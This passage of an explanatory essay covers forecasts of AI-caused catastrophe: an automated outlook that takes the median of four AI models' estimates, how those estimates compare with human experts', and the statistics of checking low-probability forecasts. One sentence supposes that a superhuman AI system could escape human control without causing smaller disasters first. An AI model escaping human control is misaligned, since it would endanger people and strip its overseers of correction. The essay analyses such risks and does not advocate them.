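The Forecasting Research Institute has nevertheless begun to publish AI systems' estimates of catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, in September. It asks four leading models for the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, and takes the median. The institute had put a similar question to human experts a few months earlier:

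| Catastrophe caused by AI | Median of four AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the four models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so the choice of model can change the estimate fivefold. The estimates may also change quickly. Twelve days after the Forecasting Research Institute published 6% for 2050, Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gave the estimate as less than 5%. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes weekly updates, which may explain the difference.

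AIRO also reports each model's forecast on the condition that AI capabilities in six months are at the 75th percentile of what that model predicted. This condition raised the estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of about 1.4, which would turn 0.47% into roughly 0.67%. AI systems have done worse on conditional forecasts, so a government should not base policy on this one yet.

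Narayanan and Kapoor complain on AI as Normal Technology that no validated method lies behind such numbers, and the models' good scores on other subjects do not answer that complaint. AIRO partly addresses it by including smaller disasters, such as AI incidents that kill 100,000 people or cause $220 billion of damage. Harford sees an advantage in this because people can observe smaller losses and may learn something from them about larger ones. If incidents that the models had rated unlikely kept happening, readers would have good reason to raise the estimates for larger disasters too. An absence of such incidents would be a weaker reason to lower those estimates, since a superhuman system that escaped human control might cause no smaller disasters first.

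### How much the results can show

The same general improvement in AI models contributed to all four surprises in the 2022 tournament, so they were not entirely separate failures. If the four events were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be the product of the superforecasters' probabilities, about 1 in 32,000. If the Olympiad gold could have happened only together with the other three, the chance of all four would be the 2.3% that the superforecasters gave the gold, or about 1 in 43.

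The same reasoning applies to the comparison between the groups. The experts' four probabilities multiply to about 1 in 500. If the outcomes were independent, the results would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the ratio would be only 8.6 to 2.3, or a little under 4 to 1. Todd's examples are also weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent, because faster progress after 2024 would raise mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue together.

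Low probabilities are particularly hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% to each of many unlikely events, while a critic thinks that 5% of them will happen. A judge counts the events that occur and sides with the critic if there are enough of them. The table shows how often the judge would be wrong if the events were independent:

| Number of forecasts | Events expected at 2% | Events expected at 5% | Judge sides with the critic at | Wrong if 2% is right | Wrong if 5% is right |
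|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 or more | 26% | 28% |
| 200 | 4 | 10 | 7 or more | 11% | 12% |
| 400 | 8 | 20 | 13 or more | 6% | 4% |

The judge needs about 400 forecasts to make errors only roughly one time in twenty. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and only some of the forecasts were near 2%. If events came in groups of ten that always either all happened or all didn't, the judge would need 4,000.

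Far fewer results exist for long-range forecasts. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, which found no good data on long-range forecasters and could not establish whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament will close in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

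Even if the answer to that question is yes, it would confirm only the first of Nielsen's three steps, human-level machines. METR's findings at Anthropic are relevant to the second, self-improvement. The economy has behaved fairly normally so far, but this is only weak evidence against the third, a transformed world, because that step is about what happens after machines have improved themselves far beyond people.
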